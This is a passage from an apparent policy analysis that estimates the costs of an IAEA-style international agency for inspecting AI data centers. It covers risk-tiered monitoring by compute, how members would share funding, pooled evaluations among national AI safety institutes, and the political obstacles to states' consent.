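The IAEA handles a similar problem by estimating how quickly each country could make a weapon by each possible route. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts these routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency checks faster routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. In almost every country where it has applied its latest method, the expected number of field visits stayed the same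 or fell.

An AI agency could rank data centers in the same way. A site with 325,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in nine days, so the agency would have to monitor it constantly with cameras or remote checks. A site with 3,250 chips would need about two and a half years, so a yearly visit might be enough. This would let the agency lower its threshold without spending 30 days a year at every small site.

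### Who would pay

Members of international bodies usually pay by a formula. The International Maritime Organization charges countries according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization according to their share of trade. Curl wants an AI body to likewise choose a measure that suits its work, and to cap what any one member pays.

Computing power would be an obvious basis for dividing the cost of an agency that inspects data centers. If the United States had three-quarters of the chips, it would owe about $112 million of the $149 million. That is over eleven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and Congress might refuse to pay it. If Congress did pay, the agency would depend heavily on one member, so a cap on each member's share makes sense.

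Voluntary money has a similar problem. Curl notes that the World Health Organization gets over 75 percent of its budget from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency for fear of losing China's money. He wants an AI body's core work to survive the loss of every voluntary contribution. The IAEA wouldn't fully meet that standard, because about two-thirds of the money it planned for monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal (€4.6 million out of €7 million) was voluntary.

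Fixed contributions also tend to fall behind the workload. For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA asked its members for only enough of an increase to match inflation. They agreed to none, which cut the planned budget by €51 million over the two years, even though the agency was already applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. The number of large AI data centers is likely to grow much faster than the number of reactors, so an AI agency with a flat budget would fall behind sooner.

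### Sharing the work between national institutes

Countries can share some costs without a treaty. In 2024, several governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Members have since tested models together, for example to see whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Each government pays for its own institute and decides what it works on. Their budgets are very unequal, with Britain's about twelve times Canada's.

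Curl found in 2024 that the network had no formal procedures for coordinating, and he thinks the barriers are more geopolitical than financial. The network can share information without waiting for every member to agree, but no member has to contribute.

Sharing tests saves the most on fixed costs. Ten institutes could split the cost of the staff time needed to build a network like Zero Energy, about $875,000. A small country could then afford tests it could never build alone, and could run them on any model it can download. Ten countries could also share the $2.4 million yearly cost of screening smaller developers' releases, at $240,000 each.

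Closed models are harder because a shared test doesn't come with access to the model or the company's records, so the institutes would have to share findings. If five institutes each examined the same ten developers at standard depth, they would spend $82.5 million in total. If each examined two developers and shared its reports with the others, they would spend $16.5 million, or $3.3 million each, and even a small country would get findings on all ten.

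Belfield expects institutes to specialize in this way, with one focusing on methods for looking inside models, for example, and another on biological risks. He thinks companies would welcome this too, because they don't want to answer the same questions repeatedly for different governments.

However, a small country would have to trust an examination it couldn't check, and if the lead institute's test had a flaw, every member would miss the same danger. Companies would also have to let an institute share what it learned in confidence. The White House's request to delay Britain's access to new American models shows that even close allies can quickly lose access. Sharing therefore helps small countries most with open-weight models, and with closed ones only as far as the developer's host country allows.

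### Consent may be scarcer than money

Curl argues that politics is probably a bigger barrier than funding for a body that enforces standards. American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the supply of AI hardware, so their governments can already set rules through export controls. They have little reason to hand that power to an international agency where they would be outvoted.

Recent events in Iran support him. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). That month the agency stopped all field inspections there because of the war, and by June it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, according to a resolution of the agency's governing board (IAEA, 2026), and the €10.5 million in the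 budget couldn't change that.

Supporters of an AI agency have a partial answer, which is to give countries a reason to join. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting inspections. That could work for most countries, since they have to import their chips. It would work less well on the two countries where inspections matter most, because US companies design most of the chips and China is developing its own.

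Incentives for countries to join also cost money. The IAEA attracts members partly by helping them use nuclear technology, and it expects to have €129.1 million for this technical cooperation in 2026, about 75 cents for every euro of its regular verification budget. At the same ratio, the $149 million AI agency would need another $112 million to help poorer countries use AI. Curl's range for sharing benefits starts much higher, at $1 billion.

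Belfield replies to the doubters that agreement can grow. He points out that governments already broadly accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that test results will give them better evidence of how serious the threat is. The IAEA's system took decades to develop, but waiting decades would be a poor plan for AI, since the number of models above 10^26 operations will triple in two years under the forecasts cited earlier.

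The shortage of consent justifies delaying a full inspectorate, but preparing for one is still worth funding. The IAEA's 2026 budget includes €900,000 for North Korea, mostly to stay ready to return if the government lets its inspectors back in. An AI equivalent could be a team of ten people, costing about $4.6 million a year, who would work out how to count chips, check records of their use and protect a company's secrets during a visit. Britain or a few smaller countries could pay for the team without anyone else's permission and test its methods at data centers whose owners volunteered.
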